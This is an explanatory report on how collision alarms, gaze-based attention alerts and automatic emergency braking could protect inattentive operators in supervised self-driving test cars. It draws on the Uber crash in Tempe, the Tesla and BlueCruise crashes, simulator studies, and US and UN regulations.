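*Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies* (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2008) describes the experiment closest to testing an alarm in a supervised car, which used adaptive cruise control. Sixty people aged 30 to 50 drove an advanced moving simulator at 65 mph for 35 minutes. Forty-eight used cruise control that could brake at up to 0.25 g, and twelve controlled their own speed. Everyone had a collision alarm. As a distraction, they did a digit-counting task like the one in the researchers' 2002 experiment, and starting the task sometimes triggered an event on the road.

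Each driver faced two events that required braking of more than 0.6 g, which the cruise control could not supply. In one, the vehicle ahead braked hard, and in the other it changed lanes to reveal a vehicle moving at 20 mph. With an alarm that combined a sound and an icon, drivers using cruise control braked as quickly as drivers without cruise control and came no closer to a collision. Only four crashes occurred in the experiment.

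Drivers responded more slowly to an alarm that combined a sound, an icon, a vibrating seat and a brake pulse than to one with only the sound and icon. A developer who wants an unmistakable alarm should therefore test the full combination before assuming that extra signals will help.

Lee and colleagues contrast the result of their 2008 experiment with those of earlier simulator experiments in which cruise control failed without an alarm. In one, the cruise control accelerated toward the car in front and more than a quarter of drivers failed to intervene. The comparison favours alarms but is indirect. Every group in the 2008 experiment had an alarm, so the experiment cannot show how much the alarm itself helped.

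The cruise control's braking also served as a warning. It began 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the alarm, and Lee and colleagues think that feeling the car slow may have been critical in bringing drivers back to the task. Templeton makes a similar point about test cars, where an operator who is looking away will normally look up if the car slows. Action suppression removed this cue when the operator most needed it.

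The drivers had other advantages over a test-car operator. They were steering, they had tried out the alarm in a practice drive, and in 35 minutes they met 14 events that called for some braking. A person who has just dealt with several braking vehicles expects another. The alarm also meant specifically that the cruise control had reached the limit of its brakes. The experiment did not test hazards that the software misjudges, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

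Many drivers also responded before they could have confirmed a danger. When Lee and colleagues sounded one false alarm, 78% of drivers moved a foot toward the brake or held it there, and 57% pressed the brake. That is encouraging for an alarm that relies on people braking when they hear it. However, the drivers with cruise control also felt their car brake, and one false alarm in half an hour is too few to show how drivers would respond once they were used to the alarm.

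### Alerts before Tesla and Ford crashes

Crash investigations cover the months and years of ordinary use that experiments leave out. However, they include only failures, because nobody files a report when a driver hears an alarm and brakes in time.

In June 2022, NHTSA described 16 crashes in which Teslas using the company's Autopilot driver assistance had hit stationary emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. The collision alarm sounded just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Detailed data from 11 of the crashes showed that no driver tried to avoid the collision between five and two seconds before it.

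The drivers therefore had time to respond, but most of the alarms came after that time had passed. These crashes are evidence that people stop watching, but they provide little evidence of how people would respond to an earlier alarm. NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, after Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen their attention alerts, and opened another into whether the recall had been enough.

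The NTSB reached a similar view of two fatal BlueCruise crashes in its March 2026 report. Both happened at night in early 2024. Each time, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The road was straight and lit, and the stopped Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The car gave him two attention alerts, each a chime with a message, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. For about six seconds after the second alert, full braking would still have stopped the car in time. He looked up but kept looking back at the screen. The NTSB gives inconsistent figures for how long he watched the road in the last five seconds, from at most 0.4 seconds to about one second. His final glance at the road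 lasted 0.2 seconds. He told the police that he had believed a vehicle was stopped in the lane but hadn't seen it clearly.

Those alerts were about his eyes and told him nothing about the Honda. He could clear them by glancing up, but an operator can glance up without taking in what is ahead. It is unknown whether a collision alarm also sounded, because the module that should have recorded it stored no data from the crash.

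In Philadelphia, the Mach-E was travelling at about 71 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash, and the Mach-E's combined radar and camera system registered the nearer one as stationary only 0.4 seconds before impact. An alarm at that point would have come too late to help even a sober driver with a foot on the brake. Because of the bend, she could have seen the stopped vehicles for only about five seconds at her speed, compared with nearly eight at 45 mph.

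The NTSB found overreliance on the automation in both crashes, as it had earlier in two Tesla crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. NHTSA's defects office has also opened an investigation after the BlueCruise crashes, WardsAuto reports. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes two more crashes in which drivers relied too much on driver assistance and got no warning. In one, on a straight, lit urban expressway in 2022, the car reacted to roadworks only as it reached them and ran into the back of an engineering vehicle.

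### Whether an alarm teaches people to stop watching

If drivers relax because the car seems to drive itself well, a reliable alarm might make them relax further. An operator who believes that an alarm will warn her of danger has less reason to watch the road, and she will then miss any hazard the alarm doesn't detect.

How much this matters depends on how many emergencies the alarm can rescue. Let $w$ be the share of emergencies in which an operator without an alarm is watching, and $w'$ the share in which she is watching once she has one. Let $k$ be the share of the remaining emergencies in which the alarm sounds early enough and she responds correctly. If an operator who is watching always copes, the alarm is worth having when

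$$w' + (1-w')\,k > w \quad\text{or}\quad w' > \frac{w-k}{1-k}$$

The table gives the level to which watching could fall before the alarm did more harm than good:

| Share of unwatched emergencies the alarm rescues | Operator who watched in 90% | Operator who watched in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 58% |
| 25% | 87% | 47% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 75% | 60% | Better even if she never watches |

The objection that alarms make operators less attentive is therefore a good one against a weak alarm. An alarm as late as one tied to Uber's software would have rescued few operators who were looking away, so even a slight loss of attention could have cancelled its benefit. An alarm that rescues half of them could make an inattentive operator look away much more often and still be a net benefit. This calculation overstates the benefit of watching, since some drivers in Victor and colleagues' study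 watched and still crashed.

There is little direct evidence on how far attention falls. The best support for the objection is Abe and Richardson's finding that drivers accustomed to early alarms responded late when the alarm failed to sound. But Lee and colleagues found that drivers kept their eyes on the road for about 68% of the three seconds after starting the counting task, whether or not they had cruise control. All of these drivers had an alarm, so the result shows that cruise control did not draw their eyes away, but it does not show what effect the alarm had. Lee and colleagues also cite a road test in which drivers with cruise control took up no more distracting tasks over three weeks, and a test-track study in which drivers with cruise control did change their behaviour. They warn that people may adapt more over longer periods.

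Operators also lose attention when they have no alarm to rely on. In the first of Victor and colleagues' experiments, 30 people supervised the XC90 with no attention alerts, after brief instructions to watch how it was driving and not to use their phones. Within half an hour, 11 of them had looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time. In the longest lapse, the person stared at the centre of the steering wheel for nearly 40 seconds. One participant was asleep when the car reached the obstacle, and pressed the accelerator when asked afterwards to brake.

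That car stopped by itself for the obstacle. Only six of the 30 drivers steered around it, and only one of those began before the automatic braking did. The Tempe operator also looked away for long periods, in a car whose collision alert she had little reason to rely on. These cases don't prove that an alarm would have left attention unchanged, but they considerably weaken the objection that an alarm makes operators less watchful, because hours of smooth driving can make an operator inattentive even without one.

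A developer could measure the effect in its own cars by alternating weeks with the alarm on and weeks with it silent, while keeping automatic braking on throughout. Cabin video would show whether operators looked away more when they had an alarm.

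## Alerts that respond to the operator's attention

A collision alarm can help an inattentive operator only once the car detects a hazard. An attention alert responds to the inattention itself, typically using a camera to track her gaze and a chime to prompt her to look up.

### How a camera detects inattention

The camera usually faces the driver from behind the steering wheel, and infrared lamps light the face at night. Software locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth and uses them to calculate which way the head is facing. It estimates gaze more exactly by comparing the centre of the pupil with the lamps' reflection on the eye. A timer runs while the head or eyes point away from the road and mirrors.

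Head direction is cheaper to measure than gaze but less precise. SAVE-IT, a five-year American research programme on distracted driving, used it because affordable cameras could not track eyes well enough. Smith, Witt and Bakowski (2008), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 15)*, describe a camera system that classified drivers as looking away when they turned their heads more than 20 degrees to either side. They reasoned that people usually turn their heads for long or wide glances. The Tempe operator was looking down, so a system that measured only sideways turning might have missed some of her glances.

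Two seconds is a common threshold for a dangerous glance away from the road. A 2006 study of everyday driving, cited in ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, found that glances longer than this at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

The legal limit for driver assistance is more generous. UN Regulation No. 171, which many countries apply but the United States does not, sets a timetable for drivers who keep looking away at more than 10 km/h. These are the latest times in the original version, published by EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database:

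| Time looking away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Show a request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration |
| 8 s | Make the request more intense, always with a sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over at once |
| 18 s | Begin a safe stop |

A carmaker can start sooner or skip stages. If a driver's inattention leads to more than one of these stops, the assistance must stay off until the next time someone starts the car.

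### When a chime would have sounded in Tempe

The NTSB found that the operator looked down toward the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road. Under the UN timetable, the car would have begun to stop at least eight seconds before she looked up.

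The timetable would not have helped with her last glance, which began six seconds before impact and lasted five. The table shows what a stricter chime could have done, assuming she took half a second to look up. She had to brake at least 1.1 seconds before impact to stop in time.

| Chime after | Sounds before impact | Time left, after looking up, to notice Herzberg and brake | Chimes in the last three minutes |
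|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4 s | 2.4 s | At least 7 |
| 3 s | 3 s | 1.4 s | 7 |
| 5 s | 1 s | None | At least 1 |

A chime that sounded after she had looked away for two seconds would have put her in nearly the same position as an operator who had been watching since the end of the bend. If it had sounded after three seconds, an ordinary response time of 1.5 seconds would have led to a narrow miss or an impact at about 13 mph. If it had been set to five seconds, it would have sounded just as she looked up on her own.

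These times are optimistic because, as in the San Antonio crash, an alert about the driver's eyes gives no information about what is in the road.

The earlier chimes could have mattered more. In the last three minutes, a chime triggered by any glance of at least three seconds would have sounded about every 25 seconds, making a television show hard to follow. But 16 of her 23 glances in those minutes were too short to trigger it, so she could have kept watching by looking for two seconds at a time.

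A limit on total time looking away would close this gap. On average, she looked down for about ten seconds in every thirty. Regulation No. 171 requires carmakers to deal with repeated short glances, for instance by resetting the timer only after a longer look at the road, but it leaves the details to them.

### Sunglasses, wandering minds and ignored chimes

Dark glasses can hide the eyes from the camera. The UN regulation allows a system to use head posture instead, but then a driver who lowers only her eyes appears to be watching the road. If the system temporarily can't judge where the driver is looking, it may keep operating as long as it keeps the car in its lane. A developer can be stricter with its own staff by banning glasses that the camera can't see through.

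An operator can look at the road while thinking about something else. The SAVE-IT team tried to detect this kind of distraction but gave up, because detecting it required expensive research equipment and the team found no response to it that drivers were likely to accept. In *Adapting Collision Warnings to Real-Time Estimates of Driver Distraction*, Smith, Witt and colleagues describe an experiment by Reyes and Lee in which drivers did a task that involved listening and speaking. The task hardly slowed their response when a vehicle ahead braked without warning, but it delayed them by up to 0.6 seconds when there were clues that the vehicle was about to brake, as if they had missed the clues. Herzberg was walking toward the car's lane for several seconds, so a preoccupied operator could have reacted to her more slowly even while facing the road.

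Looking away seems to be a bigger problem than being lost in thought. In a study that recorded everyday driving in 100 cars, drivers had their eyes off the road just before or as 11 of 15 collisions with a vehicle ahead began, and they had seemed lost in thought just before two of the 15.

People may also get used to the chime. False alarms are less of a problem than with collision alarms, because people often look away and the chime will usually sound when they have. But nearly all glances away end harmlessly, so people may learn to do only what is needed to silence the chime. Under the UN regulation, a look back at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count, which is no longer than the San Antonio driver's last glance before he crashed.

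Smith and colleagues report that SAVE-IT's live distraction alerts made drivers look away less but did not make them brake any sooner when the vehicle ahead slowed. In some cases drivers braked slightly later, possibly because the visual alert was itself a distraction.

A summary after the drive worked better. In another simulator experiment, one group of drivers got a summary of their driving after each trip, a second got the summary and live alerts, and a third got neither. The drivers who got both looked at the road for longer at first, but this effect had faded by the fourth drive. By then, both groups that got summaries were braking significantly sooner than the group without feedback, and the live alerts added little.

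An audible chime might work better than SAVE-IT's visual alerts. The test-track drivers in Victor and colleagues' study kept their eyes on the road when they got attention alerts, but only for half an hour.

### More reliance on gaze in the UN rules

Regulators are relying more on gaze monitoring as they allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel. Amendments to Regulation No. 171 took effect in September 2025 (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2025), and the responsible UN committee adopted another set in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

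The June amendments strengthen attention monitoring and require carmakers to report safety-critical events. They also allow cars to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, though drivers may have their hands off the wheel only on motorways. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) objects that the main safeguard, checking that drivers are looking ahead, cannot show whether they are ready to act.

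GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new functions came too close to automated driving.

How the regulation treats looks at screens and instruments matters for a test car with a tablet. The original regulation never counts a look at the dashboard as attention to driving, but a May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would count it as attention for up to three seconds.

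A separate UN regulation covers systems that detect signs of fatigue and warn the driver. Countries adopted it in March 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) gives 20 October 2026 as its expected starting date.

Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance, so it would not have applied to a developer's automated driving system even in a country that uses it. In the United States, when the NTSB issued its 2019 report, NHTSA's guidance only encouraged developers to consider whether monitoring was reasonable. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety report from every company testing such systems on public roads and check that each report provided for adequate monitoring of operators.

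### Uber's chime, supervisor reports and second operator

Before the crash, Uber usually checked its video of operators only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator. Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which could be judged without measuring how much she watched the road.

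Uber also encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but once operators drove alone, no colleague was in the car to see a phone in the console.

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it used a camera system made by Nauto. If the operator looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video and decided whether to act. Uber described it as a coaching tool.

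If SAVE-IT's results apply to professional operators, the reports may have been more useful than the chime. The 26.5-second glance would have triggered a report more than 20 minutes before the crash. A supervisor could have ended the trip only by reading the report as it arrived and reaching the operator. But if she had watched her phone on any earlier trip, a report from that trip could have exposed the habit even if no one read it until the next morning.

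Uber also put a second operator back in the passenger seat to log events and watch the road and the driving system. It had cut this role in 2017 to run more cars. With a second operator logging events, the person behind the wheel had less reason to look down, which left fewer downward glances for the camera to detect.

If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. But real pairs are not independent. They talk, and each may assume the other is watching, so the true figure could be much higher.

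A second operator can also recognise a pedestrian when the software doesn't. A shout three seconds before impact in Tempe would have given the driver 1.9 seconds to start braking, half a second more than Volvo's alarm, and made it clear that something was wrong ahead. This is a reason to doubt Templeton's view that one operator is probably enough with gaze monitoring, because a gaze camera can detect that the driver is looking at a phone but can't detect a pedestrian such as Herzberg.

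Uber also cut the maximum time behind the wheel from ten hours to four per shift and required a break after two. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and live monitoring began to address the oversight failures that had contributed to the crash.

### Collision alarms that adjust to gaze

A car that tracks the operator's gaze can use it to time the collision alarm. Such an adaptive alarm sounds earlier when the operator is looking away from the road and later, or not at all, when they are watching it. This could ease the tradeoff between warning early enough and sounding too often.

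SAVE-IT's adaptive alarm responded to the driver's attention by changing the assumed response time. The standard setting was 2.5 seconds, but the adaptive alarm used 0.5 seconds for a driver facing forward. When the driver looked away, the setting started at 1.5 seconds and rose steadily to 3.5 seconds over the next two seconds. In Lee and colleagues' warning-distance formula, with braking at 0.75 g from 44 mph, the alarm would sound 1.9 seconds before impact for a driver facing forward and 4.9 seconds before impact for one who had looked away for at least two seconds.

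The case for staying quiet comes from a simulator experiment in Smith, Bakowski and Witt (2008), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Phase II)*. Each driver met one emergency, with a flashing red light and a sound, the light alone, or no alarm:

| Drivers who crashed | Light and sound | Light only | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 3 of 17 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Watching the road | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 19 |

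The alarm greatly helped distracted drivers but made no measurable difference to attentive ones. In another experiment, distracted drivers who got an alarm one second earlier began braking 0.85 seconds sooner.

The complete system gave similar results on a test track. In 27 cases where the car ahead braked while the driver was entering a destination, drivers with the adaptive alarm braked 0.9 seconds sooner on average than those with the standard one.

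On public roads in Indiana, the adaptive system reduced alarms from 7.5 to 2.2 per 100 miles, and 10 of the 14 drivers preferred it. In Michigan, it suppressed 53 alarms during the adaptive drives, and Smith and colleagues judged none of them useful. It also added five that the standard system would not have given. But the Michigan drivers showed no clear preference, and most wanted both versions available. The reductions are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary car, because the researchers made the standard alarm unusually sensitive so that drivers would hear it during short trips.

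Even people who are watching may sometimes need an alarm. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, an early alarm prevented nearly all collisions among attentive drivers. Smith and colleagues suggest that low-quality projectors may have made the braking vehicle hard to see, and they note that the alarms came earlier and speeds were lower. If poor visibility explains the result, an alarm might also have helped an attentive operator in Tempe, where a person in dark clothes at night was hard to see.

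Supervisors also need the alarm because they may watch an obstacle and still wait for the car to avoid it, as some of Victor and colleagues' drivers did. An alarm that stayed silent for anyone facing forward would not have helped those drivers. A test car should therefore sound its alarm earlier when the operator looks away but keep the normal timing when she is watching.

Setting Volvo's alarm to sound earlier would not have helped in Tempe, because in the simulation it already sounded almost at the moment of detection. The operator's gaze could have been more useful for deciding when weaker evidence, such as the software repeatedly reclassifying an object, justified a beep. If the beep sounded only when the operator was looking away, an attentive operator would rarely hear it. Even the Tempe operator would have heard only about a third as many beeps, assuming that reclassifications were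 equally common wherever she looked. She was looking down while the software kept reclassifying Herzberg, so the beep could still have sounded.

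## When the vehicle should brake by itself

Automatic braking doesn't have to allow for a person's response time, only for the few tenths of a second that brakes take to build up force. The software can therefore watch a possible hazard for longer before braking, which helps because hard braking requires stronger evidence than sounding an alarm does. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, the alarm sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the automatic brake acted 1.4 seconds before. Herzberg would have walked another 1.5 to 2 metres in the 1.1 seconds between them, and a pedestrian who is still heading for the car's path at that point is less likely to stop short of it.

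### How long the brake can wait

A car travelling at speed $v$ that would otherwise reach an obstacle in $T$ seconds can still stop, at a constant deceleration $a$, as long as

$$T \ge \frac{v}{2a}$$

At the 0.92 g of deceleration that the Tempe police measured, a car travelling at 25 mph must start braking at least 0.6 seconds before it would hit an obstacle in order to stop in time. The minimum rises to 1.1 seconds at 44 mph and 1.6 seconds at 65 mph. These limits correspond to a distance of 7 metres from the obstacle at 25 mph and 47 metres at 65 mph.

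A car that starts braking $\Delta t$ seconds after the last moment hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{2av\,\Delta t}$. Because of the square root, the first tenth of a second of lateness does the most damage. These are the figures for 44 mph, assuming that the brakes reach full force at once:

| Braking starts | Deceleration needed to stop | Result of braking at 0.92 g |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s before impact | 0.25 g | Stops |
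| 2.0 s | 0.50 g | Stops |
| 1.5 s | 0.67 g | Stops |
| 1.1 s | 0.91 g | Barely stops |
| 1.0 s | 1.00 g | Hits at 13 mph |
| 0.8 s | 1.25 g | Hits at 23 mph |
| 0.5 s | 2.01 g | Hits at 32 mph |
| 0.2 s | 5.01 g | Hits at 40 mph |

Steering complicates the choice of when to brake, because a hard swerve takes only about 0.8 seconds and can still prevent a collision after it is too late to stop. If the emergency brake waited until swerving was impossible too, it would rarely interrupt a driver who was already in control, but a vehicle traveling at 44 mph would crash at 23 mph.

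The US Air Force delays automatic intervention longer than any carmaker does. Its F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. The system continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the escape path is about to touch the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself and then returns control to the pilot. Its designers ranked avoiding interference with the pilot above preventing crashes, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would not tolerate a system that kept pulling them up. Warnings alone had not been enough for pilots who blacked out and could not respond, and an operator watching a television show is in a similar position.

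The F-16 can wait until the last moment to intervene because the ground stays where the map shows it. A pedestrian may stop, speed up or turn back, so a car's prediction of a collision is still uncertain at the last moment. A car that brakes hard may also be hit by a vehicle one second behind it, while the F-16 seldom has another aircraft that close.

### Braking gently while still unsure

A car can brake gently while its software checks a hazard, rather than doing nothing or braking hard. Suppose a car at 44 mph detects a stationary obstacle two seconds ahead and needs another second to be sure. If it keeps its speed during that second, it must then brake at 1.0 g to stop in time, which is more than the Tempe road allowed. If it brakes at 3 m/s² (0.31 g) while checking, it needs only about 0.67 g afterwards, which is below even the 0.71 g limit Uber set for its system.

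If the obstacle turns out not to exist, the gentle braking will have slowed the car by 7 mph. A driver following one second behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to respond, will have closed about 3 metres of the 20-metre gap. If the car had instead braked at 0.92 g to a stop, the same driver would have hit it at about 30 mph.

Gentle braking could have started much earlier in Tempe than hard braking. At 3.8 seconds before impact, when the software began switching between classifications, the car was about 72 metres from Herzberg. Steady braking at 3 m/s² from that point would have brought the car almost to a standstill by the time it reached her, and she would have left the lane well before then. Even braking for one second and then holding a constant speed would have delayed the car by about half a second, enough time for her to walk most of another metre. The operator might also have felt the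 car slow and looked up.

Reclassification alone would be too broad a trigger for automatic slowing, as it would be for the beep. Needless slowing would also be worse than a needless beep, because it would affect the traffic behind.

### What the brakes could have done in Tempe

When Uber's system recognised the emergency, the car had 22 to 23 metres left, depending on whether its slowing for the turn is counted. Stopping in that distance requires braking at 0.82 to 0.86 g, and the road had just enough grip for that. But the margin was about a tenth of a second, and real brakes take longer than that to build force.

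Uber's limits put a stop out of reach, and the limit on jerk was more restrictive than the 0.71 g cap. If deceleration builds from zero at 5 m/s³, the speed lost after $t$ seconds is

$$\Delta v = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 \times t^2$$

After 1.2 seconds, that comes to 3.6 m/s. A braking car takes slightly longer to arrive, which raises the figure to about 4 m/s, or 9 mph. The table compares this with other limits, starting from 43.2 mph with 22.3 metres to go:

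| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.92 g at once | Stops about 1.5 m short |
| 0.92 g, building at 20 m/s³ | Hits at 16 mph |
| 0.71 g at once | Hits at 18 mph |
| 0.71 g, building at 20 m/s³ | Hits at 23 mph |
| 0.71 g, building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | Hits at 35 mph |
| No emergency braking (the actual crash) | Hit at 39 mph |

The Uber row is a little pessimistic, because the car would have hit at about 30 mph if the system had added its braking to the slowing already under way for the turn. Either way, if the one-second delay had been removed but the braking limits kept, the collision would still have been dangerous. Letting the braking build four times as fast would have helped more than raising the cap.

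### Refusing to soften a crash

In Tempe, Uber's rule against braking hard for an unavoidable collision made little difference by itself, because the delay had left only 0.2 seconds before impact. In that time, braking that built at 5 m/s³ would have slowed the vehicle by 0.1 m/s, while immediate full braking would have lowered the impact speed to about 36 mph.

The rule is much harder to defend in general. Suppose a car traveling at 44 mph needs to brake at 7.1 m/s² to stop before an obstacle, just above Uber's cap. Braking at 7 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at about 5 mph. Uber's system would instead have slowed the car gradually and, if it braked at 2 m/s², would have hit the obstacle at 37 mph. If the obstacle had been slightly farther away, the system would have braked as hard as it could and stopped the car in time.

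The difference between those two speeds greatly affects how badly a pedestrian is hurt. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that a person hit at up to 5 mph has a 75% chance of a minor injury and a 1% chance of a serious or worse one.

The case for braking was stronger when Uber's system could not stop the vehicle in time than when it could, because the evidence of a hazard was the same and the likely outcome was worse. In both cases, the system first monitored the object for a full second. If it still detected a hazard and could stop in time, it braked hard, despite the risk of an error. Uber might have defended the rule on the grounds that sensor errors can make an object suddenly appear a few metres ahead, where it will always look impossible to avoid. That would be a fair reason not to brake at the first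 sign of an object, but the system applied the rule only after the one-second delay.

### Volvo's brake in simulation and on the track

Volvo's own equipment would probably have done far better. In Volvo's simulation, the automatic brake avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing without any response from the operator. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The car did not have to stop completely in the 17 successful runs, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

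These results are somewhat optimistic, because they assume ideal sensors and braking 1.4 seconds before impact left only about 0.3 seconds to spare. If real sensors had taken half a second longer to recognise her, full braking would have started 0.9 seconds before impact, and the car would still have been going about 18 mph when it reached her original position. The NTSB also reports that City Safety could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, or 30 mph for a cyclist. From 44 mph, that leaves 14 to 16 mph, but the simulated impacts were below 10 mph.

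Track tests partly make up for this because they used real sensors. In Thatcham Research's reconstruction, the XC90 either avoided the dummy with the bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed. Euro NCAP had tested a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment, and at speeds up to 37 mph the car avoided an adult dummy crossing the road.

David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), told Claims Journal in 2018 that Herzberg might have lived if the system had been able to intervene. He accused Uber of giving up "a safety net" to teach an unproven computer to drive. The simulation and the track test support his first claim, though a dummy on a test track is easier to recognise than a woman in dark clothes on a street at night.

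### Uber's later design

When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's alarm and automatic brake on while its own system drove. According to the NTSB, Uber also phased out action suppression, began letting its system brake to reduce the severity of a crash as well as to prevent one, and let deceleration increase at 20 m/s³.

The lower testing speed helps explain why Uber saw no increase in false braking. At 25 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² can start braking as late as 0.8 seconds before impact and still stop in time, compared with 1.4 seconds at 44 mph, so the software has more time to correct errors.

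The biggest improvement was in path prediction. Uber ran its September 2018 software on the data from the crash, and the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact. It predicted that she would cross and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. From that point, braking at about 0.27 g, much less than in an emergency stop, would have stopped the car. But Uber's engineers knew which crash the new software had to handle, so this result is weak evidence of how it would have handled the next unusual pedestrian. The vehicle still needs emergency braking for cases where its predictions are wrong.

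### Alarms and automatic brakes on ordinary roads

Crash records from ordinary cars show how much automatic braking adds to an alarm. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without the equipment. Cars with only a collision alarm ran into the back of other vehicles 27% less often than cars with neither system, and cars with both an alarm and automatic braking did so 50% less often. In 2019, University of Michigan researchers found a similar gap in General Motors cars, where the alarm reduced these crashes by 21% and automatic braking reduced them by 46%.

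The automatic brake therefore roughly doubles the benefit. This fits the simulator experiments, where alarms helped mostly by getting people to look up, but a fair number of them still responded too late.

In 2025, a partnership of NHTSA and several carmakers used data on many more cars to estimate that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49%. The reduction rose from 46% in model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% in model years 2021 to 2023. For crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, the reduction was only 9%, which makes Volvo's 17 out of 20 look optimistic. Braking for a person on foot is evidently much harder than braking for the back of a car.

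These drivers were all driving the cars themselves. Automatic braking could help more in a supervised car, because the operator is slower to respond and may wait for the car to act. It could also help less, because a working automated driving system already prevents the easy crashes, leaving the unusual ones. No comparable crash statistics exist for test cars with and without automatic braking.

### False braking

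In Cicchino's study, cars with both an alarm and automatic braking were struck from behind 20% more often than cars with neither. Some of these crashes will have followed necessary stops, so the figure does not measure false braking. It does show that hard automatic stops move some of the crash risk from the front of the car to the rear.

The article *NHTSA* in Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reports that truckers have blamed false braking on overpass shadows and on guardrails in bends. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with nothing in the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation was still active in late November 2026, and another truck maker, Paccar, had recently issued a recall over its automatic brakes.

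Carmakers have also recalled vehicles because unexpected braking could lead to a rear-end collision, according to NHTSA, which has opened several defect investigations. Complaint counts are a poor guide to how often false braking happens, because most drivers whose car brakes briefly for a shadow will never report it, and the number of miles driven without incident is usually missing. NHTSA says it has too little data to estimate the rate.

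A developer can limit the danger of false braking without requiring strong evidence for every hard stop. The harm comes mostly from traffic close behind. Uber's test car had two rear-facing radars, so its software could have required stronger evidence for a hard stop when another car was close behind than when the road behind was empty. It could also have released the brakes as soon as the supposed hazard disappeared. This would help because braking for half a second is far less dangerous than braking to a stop, as the car that was hit from behind in the earlier example had done.

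### The US standard for new cars

In 2018 there was no federal rule on automatic braking to stop Uber from switching off City Safety. Congress ordered one in 2021, and in May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 for cars and light trucks. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review.

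The standard requires automatic emergency braking and a collision alarm with sound and visual signals. Both must work at speeds from just over 6 mph up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead, and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The Tempe car, at between 44 and 45 mph, would have been just within the pedestrian limit. The car must also warn its driver if the braking system develops a fault or something blocks its sensors. A carmaker may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn off the automatic braking, although the system may deactivate itself in certain situations.

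In the track tests, at speeds up to 62 mph, the car must not touch the dummy vehicle or pedestrian. NHTSA does not prescribe when or how hard the car must brake, so a car can pass by braking late and hard or early and gently.

Two further tests check for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The car fails if its system adds 0.25 g or more of braking, so a brief, very light application would pass, but the 0.31 g in the example of gentle braking would not.

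### The dispute over "no contact"

Carmakers object most to the requirement to avoid all contact. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their main US trade group, pointed out that only one of the 2023 models NHTSA tested could avoid the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and even that car did not do so on every run. In tests of three cars at 10 to 25 mph, the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds.

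That variation is serious. At 25 mph, a car that brakes 0.15 seconds too late to avoid a collision hits at about 12 mph. To pass every time, a carmaker has to make the car brake earlier than necessary on most runs, when the evidence of a collision is weaker. Toyota and Volkswagen made this argument too. Volkswagen added that pedestrians often change course to avoid a collision, so a car that brakes early will sometimes stop for a person who was about to step back.

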